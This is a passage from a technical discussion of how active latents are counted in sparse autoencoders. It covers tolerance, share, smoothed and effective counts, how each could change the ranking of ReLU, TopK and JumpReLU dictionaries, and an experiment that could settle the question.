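Here τ is a pure number, such as 1%, that has the same meaning in every set-up. It also limits the combined contribution of the excluded latents. If their directions are orthogonal, m excluded latents account for at most a fraction mτ² of the squared length of x − b_dec, which is 1% for 100 latents at τ = 1%. If all 100 pointed the same way, their sum could be as long as x − b_dec itself. That case is extreme, but it shows that the reconstruction needs checking even with a relative tolerance. The share count needs no τ and is unaffected by either kind of rescaling, because it depends only on the relative sizes of the contributions.

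### Ways of setting ε

Floating-point rounding error sets a lower limit on the tolerance ε. Single precision keeps about seven significant digits. If the state vector has a norm of 64 and the encoder weight vector has a norm of 1, the rounding error in a pre-activation is a few millionths, so an ε of 0.00001 would be reasonable.

However, the elastic net experiments used Llama in bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. I estimate that rounding the state vector's coordinates shifts a pre-activation by roughly 0.002. If ε were meant to exclude this rounding noise, 0.00001 would be about 200 times too small.

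Rounding explains few weak activations. A ReLU outputs exactly zero for every negative pre-activation, so rounding can switch a latent on only if its pre-activation was already almost zero. A numerical tolerance matters much more for encoders that never output exact zeros, such as the iterative method that O'Neill and colleagues tested.

The elastic net paper's main theorem gives no cut-off for activations on individual tokens, although the paper's theory suggests a larger value. The theorem assumes that each true feature has an average activation of at least some positive number c. The researchers argue that the variation in the state vectors would drown out a feature with a vanishingly small activation. However, c is a lower limit on the average over all tokens, including those where the feature is absent. A feature that fires at a strength of 10 on one token in a million has an average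 of 0.00001.

The tolerance can also be a fraction of each latent's maximum activation. In the comments under the post *Experiments with an alternative method to promote sparsity in sparse autoencoders*, a reader who wanted to know where latents start to respond to unrelated things preferred to look below 10% of the latent's maximum activation, rather than at the weakest tenth of its activations. If a latent's maximum is 20 but most of its activations are below 2, the first rule covers most of them and the second covers a tenth.

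A fraction of a latent's maximum does not depend on the input scale or the decoder length. But the maximum can only rise as researchers examine more text, so the cut-off depends on the sample size, and one outlier can raise it a lot. Using a fraction of the largest contribution on each token avoids the dependence on sample size, but one very strong latent could then exclude many moderate ones.

The post also reports that, among the latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens, several had weak activations that seemed to make sense. One latent fired on the second position after a new line or full stop, and more weakly on the third to fifth. A cut-off at 10% of the maximum could delete some of this information about position.

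In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) used a tolerance to study why some of a noun's active latents switch off when an adjective comes before it, as when "shovel" becomes "yellow shovel". Typically, 20% to 60% of the noun's latents switched off. They sorted the pre-activations of these lost latents into a near-zero group, between −θ and θ, and a negative group, below −θ. For JumpReLU dictionaries, they took θ from the learned thresholds. For the others, they set θ to 0.1, which they call a pragmatic choice.

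They based this number on geometry. In n dimensions, the largest number of directions that can all be at least an angle φ apart is roughly

$$e^{\,n \log(1/\sin\varphi)}.$$

Bolik and colleagues plotted the exponent for n = 768 and n = 4,096. It rises sharply as φ approaches zero, and they chose 0.1 as a value beyond the steepest part. They wanted a latent to count as near zero if its encoder direction is almost orthogonal to the state vector.

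The argument does not support the number, because at φ = 0.1 radians the formula describes directions that may be less than 6 degrees apart, which is nearly parallel. Directions within 0.1 radians of a right angle correspond to φ = π/2 − 0.1, where the exponent is only about 0.005n and the curve has no bend that would suggest a cut-off.

A pre-activation also depends on the length of the state vector, not just its angle to the encoder weights. If the weights have length one and the bias is zero, a pre-activation of 0.1 means that a state vector of length 1 is about 5.7 degrees from orthogonal to them. For a state vector of length 64, it is about 0.09 degrees. Bolik and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on length but regard it as unimportant for their purpose. It would matter a great deal if someone reused 0.1 as a tolerance for L0.

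Their results show why the choice of cut-off matters. In their main example, a JumpReLU dictionary for Gemma 3 270M, around 80% of the lost latents that had been active in earlier layers were in the near-zero group on the noun itself, and only a few were negative. Most had therefore dropped below the threshold without becoming strongly negative. A tolerance count is likely to have the same weakness, because a small change in an activation near ε can add a latent to the count or remove it.

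Researchers could instead plot the count against ε and look for a flat stretch, where the exact value hardly matters. In the Gaussian example with 40 true features and a bias of −3σ, the counts are:

| ε | Mean count per token |
|---|---|
| 0 | 62.1 |
| 0.01σ | 61.4 |
| 0.1σ | 55.9 |
| 0.5σ | 43.8 |
| σ | 40.5 |
| 2σ | 40.0 |
| 5σ | 40.0 |

Any ε between about σ and 7σ gives nearly the right answer. But the example has a clear gap between noise and signal because every true feature has the same strength. In a real dictionary, weak true features would probably fill part of the gap, and the curve might have no flat stretch. The choice of ε would then be partly arbitrary, and the whole curve would be more informative than any single point on it.

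### The smoothed count

The post on an alternative penalty uses a count with no sharp edge. It replaces the zero-or-one rule with a fraction:

$$\text{smoothed count} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{f_i}{f_i + \varepsilon}\Big].$$

An inactive latent adds zero, a latent with an activation of ε adds one half, and one with an activation far above ε adds almost one. When ε is far smaller than every positive activation, the sum is close to raw L0. When ε is far larger than every activation, each latent adds about f_i/ε, so the sum is approximately the L1 norm divided by ε.

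On the token from the first section, with activations of 10, 4, 2, 0.05 and 0.001, the smoothed count is about 3.9 for ε = 0.01 and 3.0 for ε = 0.2. A slight change in an activation changes this count only slightly. However, moderate activations count for less than one, so the smoothed count is not directly comparable with L0. With ε = 0.2, for example, a token with 50 latents at an activation of 1 has a smoothed count of 41.7. Like the tolerance count, the smoothed count also depends on the units of the activations.

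The fraction can serve as a training penalty because its slope, ε/(f + ε)², is never zero. For ε = 0.2, the slope is 5 at an activation of zero, 0.14 at 1 and 0.002 at 10, so strong activations are under much less pressure than under L1. *Experiments with an alternative method to promote sparsity in sparse autoencoders* used this penalty to train dictionaries with 24,576 latents on GPT-2 small's residual stream at layer 1. A second penalty discouraged latents from firing on fewer than one token in 100,000. The table compares three of the five dictionaries with an existing L1 dictionary.

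| Dictionary | L0 | Mean squared error | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 reference | 14.60 | 0.00110 | 3,777 |
| Smoothed count, weight 0.00003 | 19.34 | 0.00070 | 79 |
| Smoothed count, weight 0.00005 | 13.76 | 0.00078 | 94 |
| Smoothed count, weight 0.00009 | 9.27 | 0.00093 | 218 |

The L0 column counts every non-zero activation, so the smoothing was used in training but not in the reported sparsity. With a weight of 0.00005, the new dictionary had a lower L0 and about 30% less error than the reference.

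A reader asked whether the improvement came from the smoothed count or from the smaller number of dead latents. The author replied that with the smoothed count alone, half or more of the latents often died and the error was a few times higher. With the second penalty and ordinary L1, the error was similar to the new dictionaries' but L0 was about twice as high. Both penalties therefore seem to have contributed, although the author gave only approximate figures.

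The author was unsure which ε to use for training. An ε of 0.05 gave very slightly lower error than 0.2 but took more tokens to reach it. These tests show how ε affects training, but not which value would best measure the sparsity of a finished dictionary.

### Counting rules in evaluation code

Published L0 values depend on whether the code compares activations with zero or with a tolerance. The AI Safety Foundation's *l0 norm* documentation, for an open-source autoencoder library, shows a function that counts every non-zero activation. Interpreto's *Sparsity Metrics* documentation describes a metric with an adjustable tolerance, epsilon, which defaults to 0.0, so no tolerance applies unless the user sets one.

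The counting rule matters most in tools that many groups share, such as SAEBench and the training libraries SAELens and dictionary_learning. *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the SAEBench package page, recommends comparing new dictionaries with baselines over a range of L0 values, such as 20 to 200, because many of the benchmark's scores correlate strongly with sparsity. If two groups count active latents differently, they could match dictionaries that differ in sparsity and attribute the resulting difference in scores to the architecture. Readers could check for this if papers named the software version and its counting rule.

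Researchers who report a tolerance count should also state the value of ε, the scaling of the state vectors and the lengths of the decoder directions. They should include raw L0 as well, because most earlier papers report it. Karvonen and colleagues argue that no single metric captures a dictionary's quality and that researchers should report several, and the same reasoning applies to L0. If a ReLU dictionary has a raw L0 of 62 and a count of 56 at a tolerance of 0.1% of the state vector's length, a reader cannot tell whether the count would level off at 50 or keep falling at larger tolerances. Counts at 0.3%, 1% and 3% would help show which, and researchers can compute them from the same activations without retraining.

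## Whether a different count changes the ranking of architectures

A tolerance count lowers L0 much more for some dictionaries than for others. On the sparsity–fidelity plot, an L1 dictionary with many weak activations may shift far to the left, while a BatchTopK dictionary may not move at all. A large enough difference between these shifts could reverse the ranking of two architectures.

### One token under three counts

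This example is contrived to make the reversal easy to see. On one token, dictionary A, which uses a ReLU, has activations of 4, 3, 2, 1.5 and 1, plus twenty of 0.05. Dictionary B uses TopK with k = 15, and its 15 nonzero activations are all 1.467. Within each dictionary, the active directions are orthogonal and have length one. The squared activations sum to about 32.3 in both, so the reconstructions have about the same length.

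| Count | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw L0 | 25 | 15 |
| Tolerance count, ε = 0.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Share count, 99% | 5 | 15 |

B is sparser by raw L0, but A is three times as sparse by the other two counts. A's five strong latents supply 99.8% of its total and the largest four supply only 96.7%, so its share count is 5. B's fifteen latents contribute equally, so fourteen of them supply only 93.3% and its share count is 15.

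A large tolerance can also distort the comparison. Any ε from 0.05 to just under 1 gives a count of 5 for A and 15 for B, but an ε of 1.48 gives 4 for A and 0 for B. Real TopK dictionaries have activations of varied strengths, so their counts would fall gradually as ε rose.

### What it costs to leave a latent out

The table reports A's error for a reconstruction that uses 25 latents but counts only five of them. Any latent left out of the count must also be left out of the reconstruction, which raises the error.

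Suppose shrinkage has lowered a latent's activation by s, so that the state vector has a component of f + s along the latent's direction but the activation is only f. The squared error in that direction is s². Deleting the activation raises it to (f + s)², an increase of

$$(f+s)^2 - s^2 = f^2 + 2fs.$$

The share count includes the f² term, which is the latent's squared contribution, but leaves out the 2fs term, which is larger whenever f is below 2s.

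Let s be 0.2 for all of A's active latents, the value the one-latent rule gives for an L1 penalty with λ = 0.4. A's squared error is initially 25 × 0.04 = 1.0. Deleting an activation of 0.05 adds 0.0225 to this error, so deleting all twenty adds 0.45, although they contribute only 0.05 to the reconstruction's squared norm. A's point on the sparsity–fidelity plot moves from 25 latents and an error of 1.0 to 5 latents and an error of 1.45.

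A's relative reconstruction bias γ is 0.93. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also found a γ below 1 for the ReLU dictionaries they trained on a one-layer model and on Pythia-2.8B. Refitting the five surviving activations would raise each by 0.2, which would remove 0.2 of the error and leave 1.25, all from the missing latents.

A fair comparison requires B's error on the same state vector, which has a squared length of 38.3. If B has no shrinkage, an error of 1.0 requires its fifteen activations to be 1.58 instead of 1.467, which changes none of its counts. Before the deletion, A and B have the same error and B uses fewer latents, so B is better. After the deletion, A uses fewer latents but has more error, so neither is clearly better. Deciding between them would require the error of a TopK dictionary with five active latents.

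The comparison needs B's whole curve, with a separately trained dictionary at each k. Keeping only five of B's fifteen activations would give an error of about 26, but a TopK dictionary trained with k = 5 would learn different directions, suited to using fewer activations.

### How steep a TopK curve is

Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the normalised reconstruction error of their TopK dictionaries for GPT-4, which gives an idea of the slope. With n latents in total and k active, it is

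$$e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k\,\ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}.$$

The second term is the error that remains no matter how many latents the dictionary has. With 131,072 latents, the formula gives an error of about 0.336 at k = 128, 0.375 at k = 64 and 0.419 at k = 32. Each halving of k raises the error by about 12%.

This suggests a test for any cut-off. If a cut-off halves a ReLU dictionary's L0, the dictionary moves closer to the TopK curve when its error rises by less than 12% and falls further behind when its error rises by more.

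Under the formula, B's error in the example rises from 1.0 at k = 15 to about 1.21 at k = 5. A's error is higher, at 1.45 after the deletion, and still slightly higher after refitting, at 1.25, so A's threefold lead in the table disappears. The slope is only illustrative, because the example's errors are about 3% of the state vector's squared length, while the GPT-4 dictionaries leave a third or more unexplained. If the curve were steep enough to put B's error above 1.45 at k = 5, A would be ahead.

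The formula for the added error also assumes that every weak activation understates something present in the state vector. More generally, if t is the component along a latent's direction that the other latents leave unexplained, deleting an activation of f changes the error by 2tf − f². When t is less than half of f, this change is negative, so the deletion makes the dictionary both sparser and more accurate. Overlapping directions could produce such activations in a ReLU dictionary. On Pythia-70M, however, deleting weak activations raised the reconstruction error, so on balance they were reducing it.

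### Difficulties with the share count

Leaving out 1% of the squared norm raises the error of a TopK dictionary with orthogonal directions and no shrinkage by exactly the amount left out. It raises the error of a shrunken ReLU dictionary by more, nine times as much in the example. A 99% share count therefore favours the dictionary with more shrinkage unless the researcher also reports the error of the shortened reconstruction.

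Overlapping directions cause another problem, because the sum of squared contributions then differs from the squared norm of the reconstruction. Suppose A's twenty weak latents all point the same way, at right angles to the strong ones. Separately, their squared contributions still sum to 0.05, but together they add a vector of length 1. There are now three reasonable answers to how many latents supply 99% of the reconstruction:

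| Rule | Count for A |
|---|---|
| Squared contributions sum to 99% of their total | 5 |
| The partial sum is within 1% of the full reconstruction, in squared distance | 14 |
| The partial sum has 99% of the full reconstruction's squared norm | 22 |

Contributions can also cancel. Suppose two latents with opposite directions contribute 3 and 2.9, and a third contributes 0.4 at right angles to them. The first rule gives a count of 2, because the opposed pair accounts for 99.1% of the squared contributions. But the pair nearly cancels, so it supplies only about 6% of the reconstruction's squared norm, and the third latent supplies the rest. The norm of a partial sum is also a poor guide here, because the strongest latent alone has a squared norm 53 times that of the whole reconstruction.

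Exact cancellation is probably rare. In the workshop abstract on very frequent latents, most latents with a nearly opposite partner never fired together with it. But partial overlap is unavoidable when a dictionary has more latents than the state vector has dimensions. The squared-distance rule is the safest of the three because it measures how far the shortened reconstruction is from the full one. Even so, the strongest latents may not form the smallest adequate set. Finding that set requires a search, which gradient pursuit approximates.

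The choice of 99% is arbitrary. With orthogonal directions again, the example gives:

| Share | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 14 |
| 99% | 5 | 15 |
| 99.9% | 13 | 15 |
| 99.99% | 24 | 15 |

The ranking of the architectures reverses at a share of about 99.92%. The definition of the count gives no reason to choose a share below that level rather than above it.

*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) studies BatchTopK dictionaries trained on two versions of a language model. It reports a related count, the number of latents that hold 90% of the attribution mass, which is a total of the latents' estimated effects on an output. As its title indicates, the result depends on the threshold. The paper compares language models rather than dictionary architectures, but a ranking of architectures could also depend on the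 threshold.

One strong latent can also make the count very low. If one latent has an activation of 100 and forty others have activations of 1, the strong one supplies 99.6% of the squared contributions, so the 99% share count is 1. The other forty may still carry most of the information that distinguishes this token from others.

### A count without a threshold

Numerical sparsity, one of the soft counts introduced earlier, avoids the choice of a tolerance or share:

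$$\text{effective count} = \frac{\big(\sum_i f_i\big)^2}{\sum_i f_i^2}.$$

It gives 4.8 for A and 15 for B, so it ranks them in the same order as the tolerance and share counts do. Jacquier and colleagues call it a standard proxy for the effective number of active units.

Gao and colleagues use the same formula to measure how widely the effect of deleting a latent spreads across the model's output. They delete one latent at a time and record how the model's scores for every vocabulary token change, at that position and later ones. They then divide the effective count of those changes by their total number. The result was 10–14% for the latents of their GPT-2 small dictionaries and about 60% for single coordinates of the residual stream. Random vectors would give about 64%.

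The effective count is lower than the number of non-zero entries when those entries differ in size. This is why the count for a random vector is only 64% of its length, although every entry is non-zero. Similarly, if a token has 50 active latents whose strengths follow an exponential distribution, the effective count is about 25, even though many latents outside the strongest 25 may be important.

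Statisticians make a similar complaint about Hoyer's measure, which rescales the ratio of the L1 to the L2 norm to a range of 0 to 1. *A New Family of Poisson Non-negative Matrix Factorization Methods* (2026) uses the measure because it doesn't change when every value is multiplied by a constant, but concedes that it arguably measures skewness instead of sparsity.

*An Integrated Framework for Assessing Interpretability in Exploratory Factor Analysis* (2026) raises a different objection, that several negligible values can make a vector look much less sparse than it is. In dictionary A, the five strong latents alone have an effective count of 4.1, and the twenty weak ones raise it to 4.8. With 200 weak activations of 0.05 instead of twenty, the effective count would be 14.1, almost the same as B's, although the weak activations would hold only 1.5% of the squared norm. The tolerance count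 would still be 5.

The factor analysis paper addresses this by using higher powers of the values, which give small values less weight. One such count is (Σf²)² / Σf⁴. For A, it barely changes, from 2.9 with 20 weak activations to 3.0 with 200, but it is well below the number of strong latents.

The choice of count also affects other measures. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* lists L1 divided by L0, the mean activation per active latent, as a way to detect shrinkage. This ratio is 0.5 for A with raw L0 and 2.5 with the tolerance count, compared with 1.467 for B. A low ratio can therefore come from many weak activations as well as from shrinkage.

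A more basic problem with using the effective count to rank architectures is that it does not identify a set of latents. An effective count of 4.8, for example, has no matching reconstruction whose error a researcher could measure. The count can describe how concentrated a dictionary's activations are, but if it replaced L0 on a sparsity–fidelity curve, some dictionaries would get credit for latents that barely add to the count.

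### What published comparisons have tested

No published study appears to rank ReLU, gated, TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries by a tolerance or share count and compare the result with the ranking by raw L0. One may have gone unnoticed, but the best-known comparisons all use raw L0.

The closest statement on this question is the Gated paper's suggestion that pruning weak activations might help ReLU dictionaries catch up. Rajamanoharan and colleagues did not test this, and they describe the effect of weak activations on interpretability as "unclear". The closest experiment is OpenAI's, which removed activations from trained ReLU and TopK dictionaries and measured the error at each resulting L0. That error includes the effect of the removed activations, but Gao and colleagues used the experiment to study how dictionaries behave away from their training L0, not to rank the architectures again.

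Two other studies used tolerance counts. The elastic net evaluation compared its own method with TopK but gave no raw count. O'Neill and colleagues reported both counts for their iterative encoder, and the ranking reversed. Ignoring tiny values took the encoder's count from far above the L0 of their ReLU dictionary to about half that L0. That encoder never outputs an exact zero, so this result is weak evidence about architectures that do.

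Rankings by raw L0 also influence later research. Rajamanoharan and colleagues left ProLU dictionaries out of their Gemma 2 comparison because Gao and colleagues had found them less faithful than gated and TopK dictionaries at a given sparsity. An unfair count would therefore have affected which architectures they tested. The count was probably fair to ProLU, which has its own threshold, but the same reasoning would exclude a ReLU dictionary with a cut-off, which few researchers have tried.

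### Implications for ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU

ReLU dictionaries have the most to gain from a different count. With a cut-off applied, a ReLU dictionary has the same form as a JumpReLU dictionary with a single threshold, so the two differ only in how they were trained. L1 training leaves the surviving activations too small, and it may also have produced worse directions. In the Gated paper's test, correcting the activation sizes of a frozen ReLU dictionary closed only a small part of the gap. Unlike that correction, a cut-off would remove latents from the count. I therefore expect ReLU to move closer to the other architectures without overtaking them, but I can only guess by how much.

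For TopK, a small tolerance should change little, because the activations that fill spare places are usually well above zero. A share count could change more, because dictionaries with the same k can distribute their activations differently. In an experiment by Jacquier and colleagues with k = 64 on CLIP's image representations, an ordinary TopK dictionary explained 82.4% of the variance, and one trained with their ratio penalty explained 82.6%. When they trained a classifier to recognise image categories from only the largest few activations, both dictionaries eventually reached an accuracy of about 82%, but the one with the ratio penalty needed far fewer latents to do so.

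A tolerance below the thresholds leaves the counts of JumpReLU and BatchTopK dictionaries unchanged. The cut-offs of BatchTopK dictionaries can be well above a typical tolerance. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, they were between 0.783 and 0.787 in three training runs on one version of the language model, and between 0.741 and 0.743 on the other, so an ε of 0.1 would not have changed any of the counts.

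A threshold does not guarantee a low count. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) tested several activation functions with 24,576 latents on 768-dimensional state vectors. JumpReLU with a jump of 0.0001 had a higher L0 than all the others, including ReLU, and was the only one to exceed 768. With a jump that small, JumpReLU is almost a ReLU, and a tolerance of 0.01 could remove many activations from its count.

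JumpReLU, gated and TopK dictionaries differed so little on Gemma 2 9B that a modest change in the count could reverse their ranking. Ignoring activations below a tolerance is unlikely to do this, because all three architectures usually exclude the weakest activations already. A share count might, if one architecture concentrated its contributions in fewer latents, but the output-based count showed almost no such difference between gated and JumpReLU dictionaries at most layers of Gemma 2 9B.

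### An experiment that would settle the question

The experiment needs ReLU, gated, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU dictionaries with the same number of latents, trained on the same state vectors at about eight sparsity levels each. Karvonen and colleagues' collection of more than 200 dictionaries could supply many of them. The procedure would be:

1. On text that none of the dictionaries trained on, delete every contribution below a fraction τ of the state vector's length. Repeat for about a dozen values of τ from 0 to 5%.
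2. At each τ, count the surviving latents, and compute the reconstruction error and downstream loss from those latents alone.
3. Learn a scale and a shift for each surviving latent, on separate text, and measure both again.
4. For each architecture, draw the lowest curve through all of its points, with and without deletions.
5. Compare the curves at the same counts, such as 20, 50, 100 and 200.

Using a fraction of the state vector's length avoids the problem of units. A fair comparison gives every architecture the same deletions and refitting, because TopK and JumpReLU might benefit from them too.

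The comparison needs both reconstruction error and downstream loss. Gao and colleagues found that the two were closely related across their trained dictionaries with the same L0, but that the relationship could break down when they changed k after training. Deleting near-zero activations is a similar change, so a low reconstruction error would not guarantee a low downstream loss.

Comparing the curves at equal counts answers an objection that Bussmann and colleagues raised to the Gemma 2 evaluation. For some comparisons, the JumpReLU researchers chose the dictionaries closest to a target L0, so the sparsity of those they compared differed significantly. Interpolating between neighbouring points avoids this mismatch if there are points on both sides of the target.

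Detecting small differences between architectures also requires repeated training runs. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, the mean squared error varied by about 0.2% between three runs, which suggests that three runs would be enough to detect differences of a few per cent. The paper also compares its models on the same token positions and treats blocks of 1,024 tokens as the units of observation, since neighbouring tokens are not independent. The same method would suit this experiment.

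The result for ReLU could then be a single number at each count, the share of its gap to TopK that deletion closes:

$$G = \frac{E_{\text{ReLU}} - E_{\text{cut}}}{E_{\text{ReLU}} - E_{\text{TopK}}}.$$

The three errors come from the original ReLU curve, the ReLU curve with deletions and the best TopK curve, all at the same count. If they were 0.40, 0.37 and 0.30, G would be 0.3. A value near 0 would mean that weak activations had hardly affected the ranking, and a value of 1 or more would mean that they explained all of ReLU's disadvantage. Calculating G with and without refitting would show how much of the remaining gap came from shrinkage.

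Interpretability should be tested separately, because a cut-off could make latents easier to understand even if G stays near 0. The human ratings in the Gated paper would not have detected this, because raters judged latents mainly by their strongest activations. Twelve raters judged 342 latents from Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B and scored the gated latents 0.13 higher on a scale from 0 to 2, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.06). A better test would show raters examples from the whole range of each latent's activations, before and after deleting those below the cut-off.

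Tests on language models cannot show whether the deleted activations were spurious, so the same procedure should also be run on *SynthSAEBench*, where the active features are known. Its state vectors have an average length of 28, chosen to match a layer of Pythia-160M, so a τ of 1% corresponds to an activation of about 0.28. That is far below the benchmark's typical feature strengths, so τ can be raised well above 1% before it starts to remove typical true activations.
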